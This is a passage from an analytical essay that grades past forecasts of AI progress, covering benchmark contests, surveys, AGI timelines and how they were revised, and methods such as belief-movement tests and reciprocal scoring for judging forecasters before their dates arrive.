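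In 2026, after the correction, Sarma and colleagues repeated the original claim that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", without mentioning the error. The comparison with past failed predictions holds up better, because it doesn't depend on who was an expert. People in both 1970 and 2005 tended to say "about twenty years", so at least one group was wrong by decades.

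### Kurzweil's report card

Ray Kurzweil made many more checkable predictions than most futurists. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers from the forum LessWrong to grade the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and they rated fewer than half as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019, the figure was about a quarter.

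The volunteers weren't a random sample, and they sometimes disagreed about the same prediction, but they had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous. Much of the gap comes from how strictly a grader treats dates and quantities. Kurzweil expected people to produce most of their text by dictation in 2009. Nearly everyone was still typing that year, but speech recognition became good and common some years later, so a lenient grader can credit him with seeing where the technology was going.

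In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh included the same book among five case studies. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that rewards forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the first results.

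The largest surprise was on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best score when the contest began was 6.9%. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They had given results this high very little probability. AI also improved somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly at classifying images altered to fool it.

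Some of this was bad luck. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, and a day's delay would have made the forecast look much better. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his 90% interval for MMLU would have included the result. He didn't think the same was true of his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety team about $2,500 for an estimate of the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on its width. They gave about a 75% chance that the 2026 score would be lower than the one AI reached in 2022.

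Forecasts for the following year show that such results were possible to predict. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports June 2023 scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt had published eleven months earlier. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month and could read his published reasoning, but the MMLU result was still far outside the range they predicted.

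Steinhardt stresses that two questions are a tiny sample. His reasoning is perhaps better evidence than his scores. He listed the improvements he expected to raise the MATH score and roughly how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that bigger models would also learn from more data.

After the first year, Steinhardt guessed from informal conversations that AI experts would have done even worse than the forecasters. He reversed that view after the second year, because experts who had made formal forecasts elsewhere seemed to be doing better than generalists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, still cites him for the claim that experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did.

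### The persuasion tournament and the expert panel

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the widely differing extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The 169 experts and superforecasters also answered short-term questions. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

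| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Individually, the experts' probabilities aren't terrible, but the superforecasters' are harder to defend. If the four outcomes were independent, all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But better language models contributed to all four, and if the outcomes amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. Both groups made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, so the table is weak evidence of how well they would forecast now.

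Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

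Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules work well. For the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

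The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. But the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and how worried they were about human extinction were all close to zero, so this record doesn't show which group's estimate of extinction through AI deserves more trust.

A bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad shows how little a single result can reveal about forecasters' judgement. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of reaching gold level by 2025, and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects smoother progress, gave it 8%. AI did reach gold level. That result was twice as likely under a 16% forecast as under Christiano's, so it is some evidence for Yudkowsky's judgement. A failure would have favoured Christiano by only 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Both forecasts implied that AI would probably not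 win gold.

Few of the questions put to the institute's current expert panel have been settled, but the early signs point the same way as the tournament. METR's result for the Mythos preview, published before the spring 2026 survey closed, already covered more than four-fifths of the rise in time horizon that the median expert expected by December. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute itself suggests that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Some panelists may not be, since the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems on a competitive programming benchmark by 2030.

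The panel also forecast when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, this has probably happened. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has a stake, but its complaint is a reason to score the panel on its full probabilities.

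### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. AI Digest recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with what happened.

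| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
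| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the ones for MATH in 2022. Two were almost exactly right, and the errors on the other benchmarks went in both directions. Some forecasters were wrong about Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

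The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect faults in the benchmark. Epoch AI doubted this, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because AI often failed them. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that reject correct solutions.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, though three questions about one company's decisions are a very small test. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.

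AI Digest repeated the forecasting exercise for 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Nobody can fully score the answers until the year ends.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own *AI 2027* scenario after the first year. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months. At 75%, it would take 32 months.

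A single figure for overall pace hides large differences between individual predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that the scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5%. The actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Anyone who combines such results must choose which measures to include and how to weight them, and in this case the people choosing had also written the scenario. But they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how they resolved it, so outsiders can try other weights.

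Outsiders have trouble grading the AI 2027 scenario because many of its claims concern what companies do in secret. An outsider's market, *Which AI 2027 predictions will be…* (2025), leaves out questions that nobody could settle, such as whether the leading company has a hidden AI system helping with its research. It also leaves out investment and electricity use, at least until someone shows its creator how to measure them. Outsiders' grades would therefore mostly cover easily visible developments, although the scenario's claims about AI doing AI research matter more to the date it forecasts.

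"Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. An outside review, *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), grades eight of its major predictions. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to drift towards a preferred answer. But "on track" is itself a forecast, and AGI could fail to arrive by 2027 even if most of the smaller predictions were still marked "on track".

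### Company heads and sceptics

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any individual human around the end of 2025. By March 2026 he had moved his date for AGI to the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's anonymous scorecard, *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

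Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. According to the scorecard, this was quietly narrowed to a claim about code at Anthropic after the deadline passed. Even there, the company put Claude's share of its merged code at "over 80%" in May 2026, eight months after Amodei's latest date. He was wrong about the date, and badly wrong about how widely the forecast would apply. But Anthropic says the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, and a forecast that it would stay there would have been less accurate than his.

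The scorecard also counts as a failure the promise by Sam Altman of OpenAI that GPT-5 would be "transformative". That verdict is more a criticism than a graded result, because Altman didn't say how to test whether a model was transformative.

Sceptics have made the same kinds of mistakes, though mostly about particular abilities rather than dates. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence and might not want to play. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a language model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer questions about situations like this before the end of the year. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told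 them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a more careful example because its author had attached probabilities to the predictions. One gave an 80% chance that, at the end of 2026, AI would still be unable to play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training or much outside help. By June, one model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play, and the author marked the prediction as apparently wrong. Predictions made at 80% should fail about one time in five, so one failure does not by itself show poor forecasting. Hofstadter and LeCun gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how surprised they should have been.

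### Too early on AGI, too low on benchmarks

Past forecasts don't show that people tend to expect AGI too soon, even if they suggest that people expect benchmark scores too late. Every AGI date that has passed was too early, but none could have been too late, because AGI doesn't exist yet.

The underestimates on benchmarks are more informative, because those forecasts could have missed on either side. These underestimates were largest in 2021 and 2022 and had mostly disappeared by 2025. Forecasters may have learned from their mistakes, or it may be easier to extend a trend once several years of scores exist. The forecasters also changed. The AI Digest respondents were enthusiasts, and the institute's more mainstream panel still seems to be guessing low in 2026. A reader shouldn't automatically raise every forecast of a benchmark score to correct for past pessimism, because doing so would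 have made the forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 worse.

The choice of benchmark also affects how a forecast turns out, because developers train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes fast progress on them more likely. Progress was slower than Steinhardt's forecasters expected on classifying images altered to fool the model, a task on which few companies were competing.

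Forecasts from the oldest of AI Impacts' surveys have had similarly mixed results. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the survey, which asked researchers in 2016 about dozens of narrower abilities, partly so that later readers could check how reliable the forecasts were. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but language models could do that about three years earlier. They also expected AI to drive trucks better than people by 2027, and it looks much less certain that this date was too late.

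Forecasts of economic effects have missed in both directions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected about half the actual revenue. The survey gave them an old figure for OpenAI, but this explains little of the error. Epoch AI calculates that even if respondents had started from the correct figure of $6.4 billion and applied the fastest growth that many of them assumed, they would have forecast $19.2 billion, a threefold increase, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

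Forecasts of what AI would do for workers have more often been too high. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously be better within five years, perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that AI tools would cut the programmers' working time by nearly 40%. Sarma and colleagues report that the programmers took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and used the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't measure the effect of current AI. But it shows that experts and the workers themselves can get the direction of an economic effect wrong, while customers are paying much more for AI than anyone forecast.

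### Remembered hits

The forecasts above were written down and graded whatever the result, but people usually hear about an old forecast because it came true. If 1,000 people each make ten unrelated predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, about six people will get at least six right by luck alone. Their records will look impressive, and few readers will hear about the other 994 people.

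Even honest forecasters can seem more accurate than they are when their successes are listed separately. The State of AI Report's yearly grades include its failures, but its page *State of AI Report Predictions* has the heading "The Calls We Got Right". The page lists an American backlash against data centres among the strongest calls, with a note that the published grade was only "partial" because the prediction also required an effect on the 2026 elections. A reader who sees only this page can't tell whether there were 30 hits in 40 attempts or in 300.

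A forecast can also come true because its conditions were easy to meet. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on "a major leaderboard". It counted this as correct because a Chinese model, Kimi K3, reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026. It acknowledged beside the grade that this wasn't an overall lead. But there are many leaderboards, so a Chinese model was much more likely to top at least one than to top any particular one.

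Some graders are generous. The AI Prophecy Index, an anonymous website that tracks predictions by well-known people in AI, confirmed a prediction of more than $100 billion in AI revenue by adding up all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. That revenue includes ordinary storage and computing, and the index acknowledges that the companies don't report AI revenue separately.

A list of questions fixed in advance prevents most of this, but some results can still be missing. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, some of them for more than six years ahead. When Prieto (2023) analysed the results in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, only 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. An early count like this is most likely to leave out the long-range questions, which provide the most evidence about whether anyone can forecast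 AGI.

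## Judging a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can give a final score to a forecast of AGI by 2040 until AGI arrives or 2040 ends. Until then, a reader can check whether events so far fit the forecast, whether the forecaster has revised it sensibly, and whether the earlier events it implies are happening. Researchers have also tried scoring forecasters by how well they predict one another's answers.

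### Years that pass without AGI

Suppose that in 2022 Dana gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and Omar gave it 10%. If 2026 ends without AGI, Omar had given that outcome a 90% chance and Dana 50%, a ratio of 1.8 to 1. A reader who had trusted their forecasts equally should then put 1.8/2.8, or 64%, of her trust in Omar's.

That is a small shift, whereas the ratio would have been 5 in Dana's favour if AGI had arrived. Most published timelines also put so little probability on their first few years that AGI's absence in those years barely helps to tell them apart. If one forecaster gave 5% and another gave 1%, the ratio is only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

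The absence of AGI so far is even weaker evidence about future years. Suppose Dana and Omar had each given a 40% chance to AGI arriving between 2027 and 2030, bringing Dana's total by 2030 to 90% and Omar's to 50%. Once 2026 has passed without AGI, each should divide that 40% by the probability they had given to AGI not arriving by then. Dana's chance of AGI by 2030 becomes 0.4/0.5, or 80%, and Omar's becomes 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The reader, who now trusts Omar somewhat more, gets 57%, down from 70% in 2022. She would have got 62% if she still trusted them equally, so finding out who did better changed her estimate by only five points. Like Davidson's formula, her calculation ignores how much AI has improved in the meantime.

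Some forecasts can't be checked this way. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based all its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a government or a company does, a missed date won't count against the group.

### Why nobody should expect to revise in a known direction

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and a company will publish some test results next month. Good results would raise her estimate to 60%, and bad ones would lower it to 30%. If A is the arrival of AGI by 2035 and E is good results, the laws of probability require that

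P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the estimates she might hold next month, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and it has to equal the estimate she holds today. She must therefore give good results a one-in-three chance, because 1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 30% = 40%. If she thought good results were more likely than that, her average estimate for next month would be above 40%, and she should raise today's estimate.

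*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) builds on this rule. In one example, a candidate will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Every quiet day improves his chances slightly, and a single gaffe would end them. An observer can be almost sure that her estimate will rise tomorrow, but the possibility of a large, unlikely fall balances the small, likely rise. By contrast, each quiet month should slightly lower the probability of AGI by 2035, because AGI might have arrived that month and didn't.

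A forecast date that keeps moving later isn't always a sign of bad forecasting. If someone gives AGI a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, their median date stays about 13.5 years away for as long as AGI doesn't arrive. Under Davidson's formula, which lowers the yearly chance after each year without AGI, the median date moves two years later each time.

Both of those forecasters must have spread their probability over many decades. Suppose instead that someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036. Her median is the end of 2031, and each year that passes without AGI should push it back by only six months. If she pushes it back by a full year every time, the other six months come from a change in her views about AI, and she should give her readers a reason for that change.

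### Changing one's mind too much

If a forecaster overreacts to every headline, her upward and downward changes might cancel out, so her average change would look fine. Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect the overreaction by comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty over a series of her probabilities for one event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes between successive probabilities. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her current probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If she is rational, the two quantities should be equal on average.

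For a single revision from p to q, some algebra gives

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

Before the news arrives, p is fixed and the expected value of q is p, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Its sum over any number of revisions is also zero on average. The equality still holds if the forecaster publishes only some of her estimates.

A forecaster might give an event successive probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. The squared changes are 0.04, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.09, a total of 0.26, but uncertainty fell by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. Her forecasts moved six and a half times as much as the fall in uncertainty would warrant, because they kept crossing 50%.

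One such sequence proves little, since the equality holds only on average. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone watching two coin tosses and estimating the chance that both land heads. Her estimate starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0%, and her movement is 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, and her movement is 5/16. The average, 3/16, equals her initial uncertainty, but half the time her movement is greater than that, even though she is perfectly rational.

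Augenblick and Rabin prove that someone who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.065, and their numerical work suggests that the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. At the rate of the sequence above, reaching even 1.31 would take about 20 revisions. One sequence can't show that someone moved too little, either, because an observer of a candidate who never makes a gaffe can correctly move to certainty in tiny steps.

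The test becomes useful with many sequences. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much. People who revised their forecasts a lot for one event also tended to do so for others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they probably overreact to each month's benchmark scores and underreact to a result like METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic.

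Pooling AI forecasters helps less than pooling forecasts of 300 separate events, because AI forecasters all revise on the same news.

### How some well-known dates have moved

People usually publish median dates for AGI, but the movement test doesn't work on dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of estimates of a quantity could come from a rational forecaster unless we know the quantity's possible range. A reader can instead turn the dates into probabilities of a fixed event, since a median of 2030 means a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. But the test's (2p − 1) term is zero at 50%, so the first revision of a median can never fail the test.

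According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus estimates went from roughly fifty years away to five before 2025. The median date for the first general AI system then moved 29 months later in the 13 months to March 2026.

The passage of time, rather than a loss of confidence in AI, could explain much of this shift. In February 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance of AGI by some point in 2026. Suppose 10% of the total probability fell in the 13 months that then passed without AGI. Ruling those months out moves the median to the old 55% point, or to the old 60% point if 20% fell there. Since eight years separated the old 50% and 75% points, the median could have moved by up to a year and a half in the first case and up to three years in the second without anyone changing their mind about AI. The people answering the question may also have changed.

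Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project left a better record because they also gave reasons. The table uses the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The last row subtracts the year and a half by which the project said its medians had moved by April. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, except that Lifland's 2021 figure was for transformative AI.

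| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

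In early 2026 several newspapers overstated how far Kokotajlo had postponed his date. They compared the year that *AI 2027* had treated as most likely with a new median, or with the output of a model run on Lifland's settings. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 by publication, and by January 2026 it had moved later by about two and a half years.

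The distance to Kokotajlo's date has both shrunk and grown. He kept the date at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while the distance shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. During 2025 he moved the date later by nearly three and a half years, and in April 2026 he moved it earlier. He attributed the first of the 2025 changes mainly to an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gap between benchmarks and real work. For the April change, the group cited the faster trend METR had measured, results from new models and Anthropic's revenue. But part of that change rested on how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling every four months, and at that rate the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

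Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. In 2021 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at a little over 10%, and by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, meaning he gave it a 50% chance by then. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance should later raise that to 50% at most one time in five, because otherwise the average of their future estimates would be above 10%. So either something fairly surprising happened or his first estimate was too low.

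His reasons are more informative than the count. In July 2022 he had just seen AI do far better on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than he had forecast. In December 2024 RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed. Those results could have been low and moved him the other way. But he has forgotten why he moved to 2035 in mid-2024, and thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. If he knew beforehand whom he would be spending time with and what they believed, he could have predicted the direction of that change. In that case, he should have taken their opinions into account beforehand or not let their company move him.

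Some forecasts change only because the forecaster has thought about them again. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update said their dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then worked through the numbers and found that they were close to Lifland's. The commenter added that their views weren't very stable. Changes like this move a forecast without reducing its uncertainty, so readers should put little trust in its third digit or the month it names.

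The group's much earlier dates of November 2026 rested on METR's report, which could have shown a slower pace. But because the condition changed in August, readers can't compare them directly with the dates in the table. Some of the earlier forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns and others didn't.

A forecaster can make her revisions much easier to judge by saying in advance what would cause them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people whose plans assume a late date should reconsider if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

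### Nearer events that divide forecasters

A date for AGI usually depends on beliefs about what will happen before then. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Readers can use the model to work out some of the beliefs behind a date. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals.

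Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would arrive when uplift reached 20. Uplift minus 1 would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028. On these estimates, uplift should be 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June 2027.

Suppose a sceptic agrees about the present but expects a doubling time of 15 months. She forecasts the automated coder for the end of 2031 and an uplift of only 2.6 in June 2027. The two forecasters can learn a good deal about who is right within a year, well before either's date for the automated coder.

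They would first need to agree on how to measure uplift. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put it at about 4, twice what Kokotajlo estimated in August. He treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound. Current estimates are so far apart that each forecaster could easily claim in June 2027 to have been right.

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed conditional trees to find good questions more systematically. Experts name events in the next few years that would substantially change their probability of some later outcome, and the researchers arrange these events into branches by date. Forecasters can compare such questions using the algebra of the movement test. The forecaster at 40%, who would go to 60% after good results and 30% after bad ones, expects a squared change of 1/3 × 0.2² + 2/3 × 0.1², or 0.02. Her uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. She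 therefore expects the results to remove about 8% of her uncertainty, and she can compare this percentage with those for other questions.

A question can be informative in this sense and still not help decide which of two people is right. If both give good results a one-in-three chance, neither outcome favours one over the other. The best questions are those they disagree on and whose answers would change their minds about AGI.

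Such questions may not exist for every disagreement. A follow-up to the 2022 persuasion tournament, described in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, found that many disagreements about AI risk came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Someone who thinks the world usually absorbs new technology without upheaval may not change that view because of one benchmark.

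A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* makes many intermediate forecasts. Kokotajlo stretches the rest of its timeline to match the pace of events so far. In August, his group estimated that pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

This test is weaker than it looks. The August estimate left out the scenario's old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including its badly missed forecast for SWE-bench Verified. A single figure for pace also can't account for events that turn out differently rather than late. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group acknowledged that this apparently hadn't happened. A correct prediction favours the scenario only if people who forecast later dates expected something else,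 and many of them also expected revenue and benchmark scores to rise.

Two people who make a public bet have to agree on a question and its rules. At the end of 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus staked $2,000 for charity and Brundage staked $20,000. Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of success (20/22) to break even on average, so he was either very confident or willing to pay for the publicity. Marcus gains on average at any lower chance, so he could have accepted the bet while thinking that AI would probably succeed. Losing would therefore be weak evidence that his real estimate was bad. Readers would learn more if both bettors also published their probabilities.

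### Scoring forecasters against each other

Some questions about AGI won't have answers for decades. For such questions, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and asks everyone the same question. Each person's prize depends on how close her answer is to the other team's median.

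The reasoning is that if a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and aim for the truth, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Forecasters scored on how closely they match each other could agree on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could answer zero without doing any work and agree perfectly. But if two of them know that the third will do serious research whatever they do, they can match her forecast only by doing serious research too.

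Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, 1,284 paid volunteers forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. One group could win prizes for accuracy under Brier scoring, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win them only by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the panel-matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which scored the full ranges the volunteers gave, the panel-matching group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

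The method can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring. However, the volunteers were trying to match superforecasters who were more accurate on the main measure than any other group. Nobody knows whether a panel forecasting AGI would be a good target to match.

The second study used questions that nobody can settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American deaths from Covid-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy, though the studies defined these orders in different ways.

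The same forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could be checked against actual counts. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the count was just under 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. A forecaster who had foreseen the 2021 figure would probably have earned more by submitting a number near 110,000 instead.

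The method can't detect an error that all the forecasters share. In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster's private estimate is centred on the true value, so her best guess at the others' average is also her best guess at the truth, and she reports it. Suppose instead that everyone's estimate is too low by the same amount and nobody knows it. Their reports will be too low by that amount, but they will agree as closely as before and win the same prizes. If the question were when AGI will arrive, two teams of enthusiasts could agree on 2028 and two teams of sceptics on 2070, and all four would score very well.

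Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using what only they know. A person who has seen an unreleased model can expect a better score by ignoring it if the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams help when the fact is in an untranslated article, but not when it is a company secret that no member of the other team could have found. Even in the Covid-19 study, 7 of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

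Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters can now aim for an already published number. The medians from the 2022 tournament are an obvious target for anyone answering the same questions about extinction. For AGI, two teams could both aim for the Metaculus median and so agree without thinking about AI at all.

The method may work better for choosing questions than for choosing a date. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using it to judge, among other things, which short-term questions are most informative about distant outcomes. The forecasters could still share a mistake about which questions matter, but events would at least settle the questions they pick within a few years.

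## Whether the form of a forecast changes its standing

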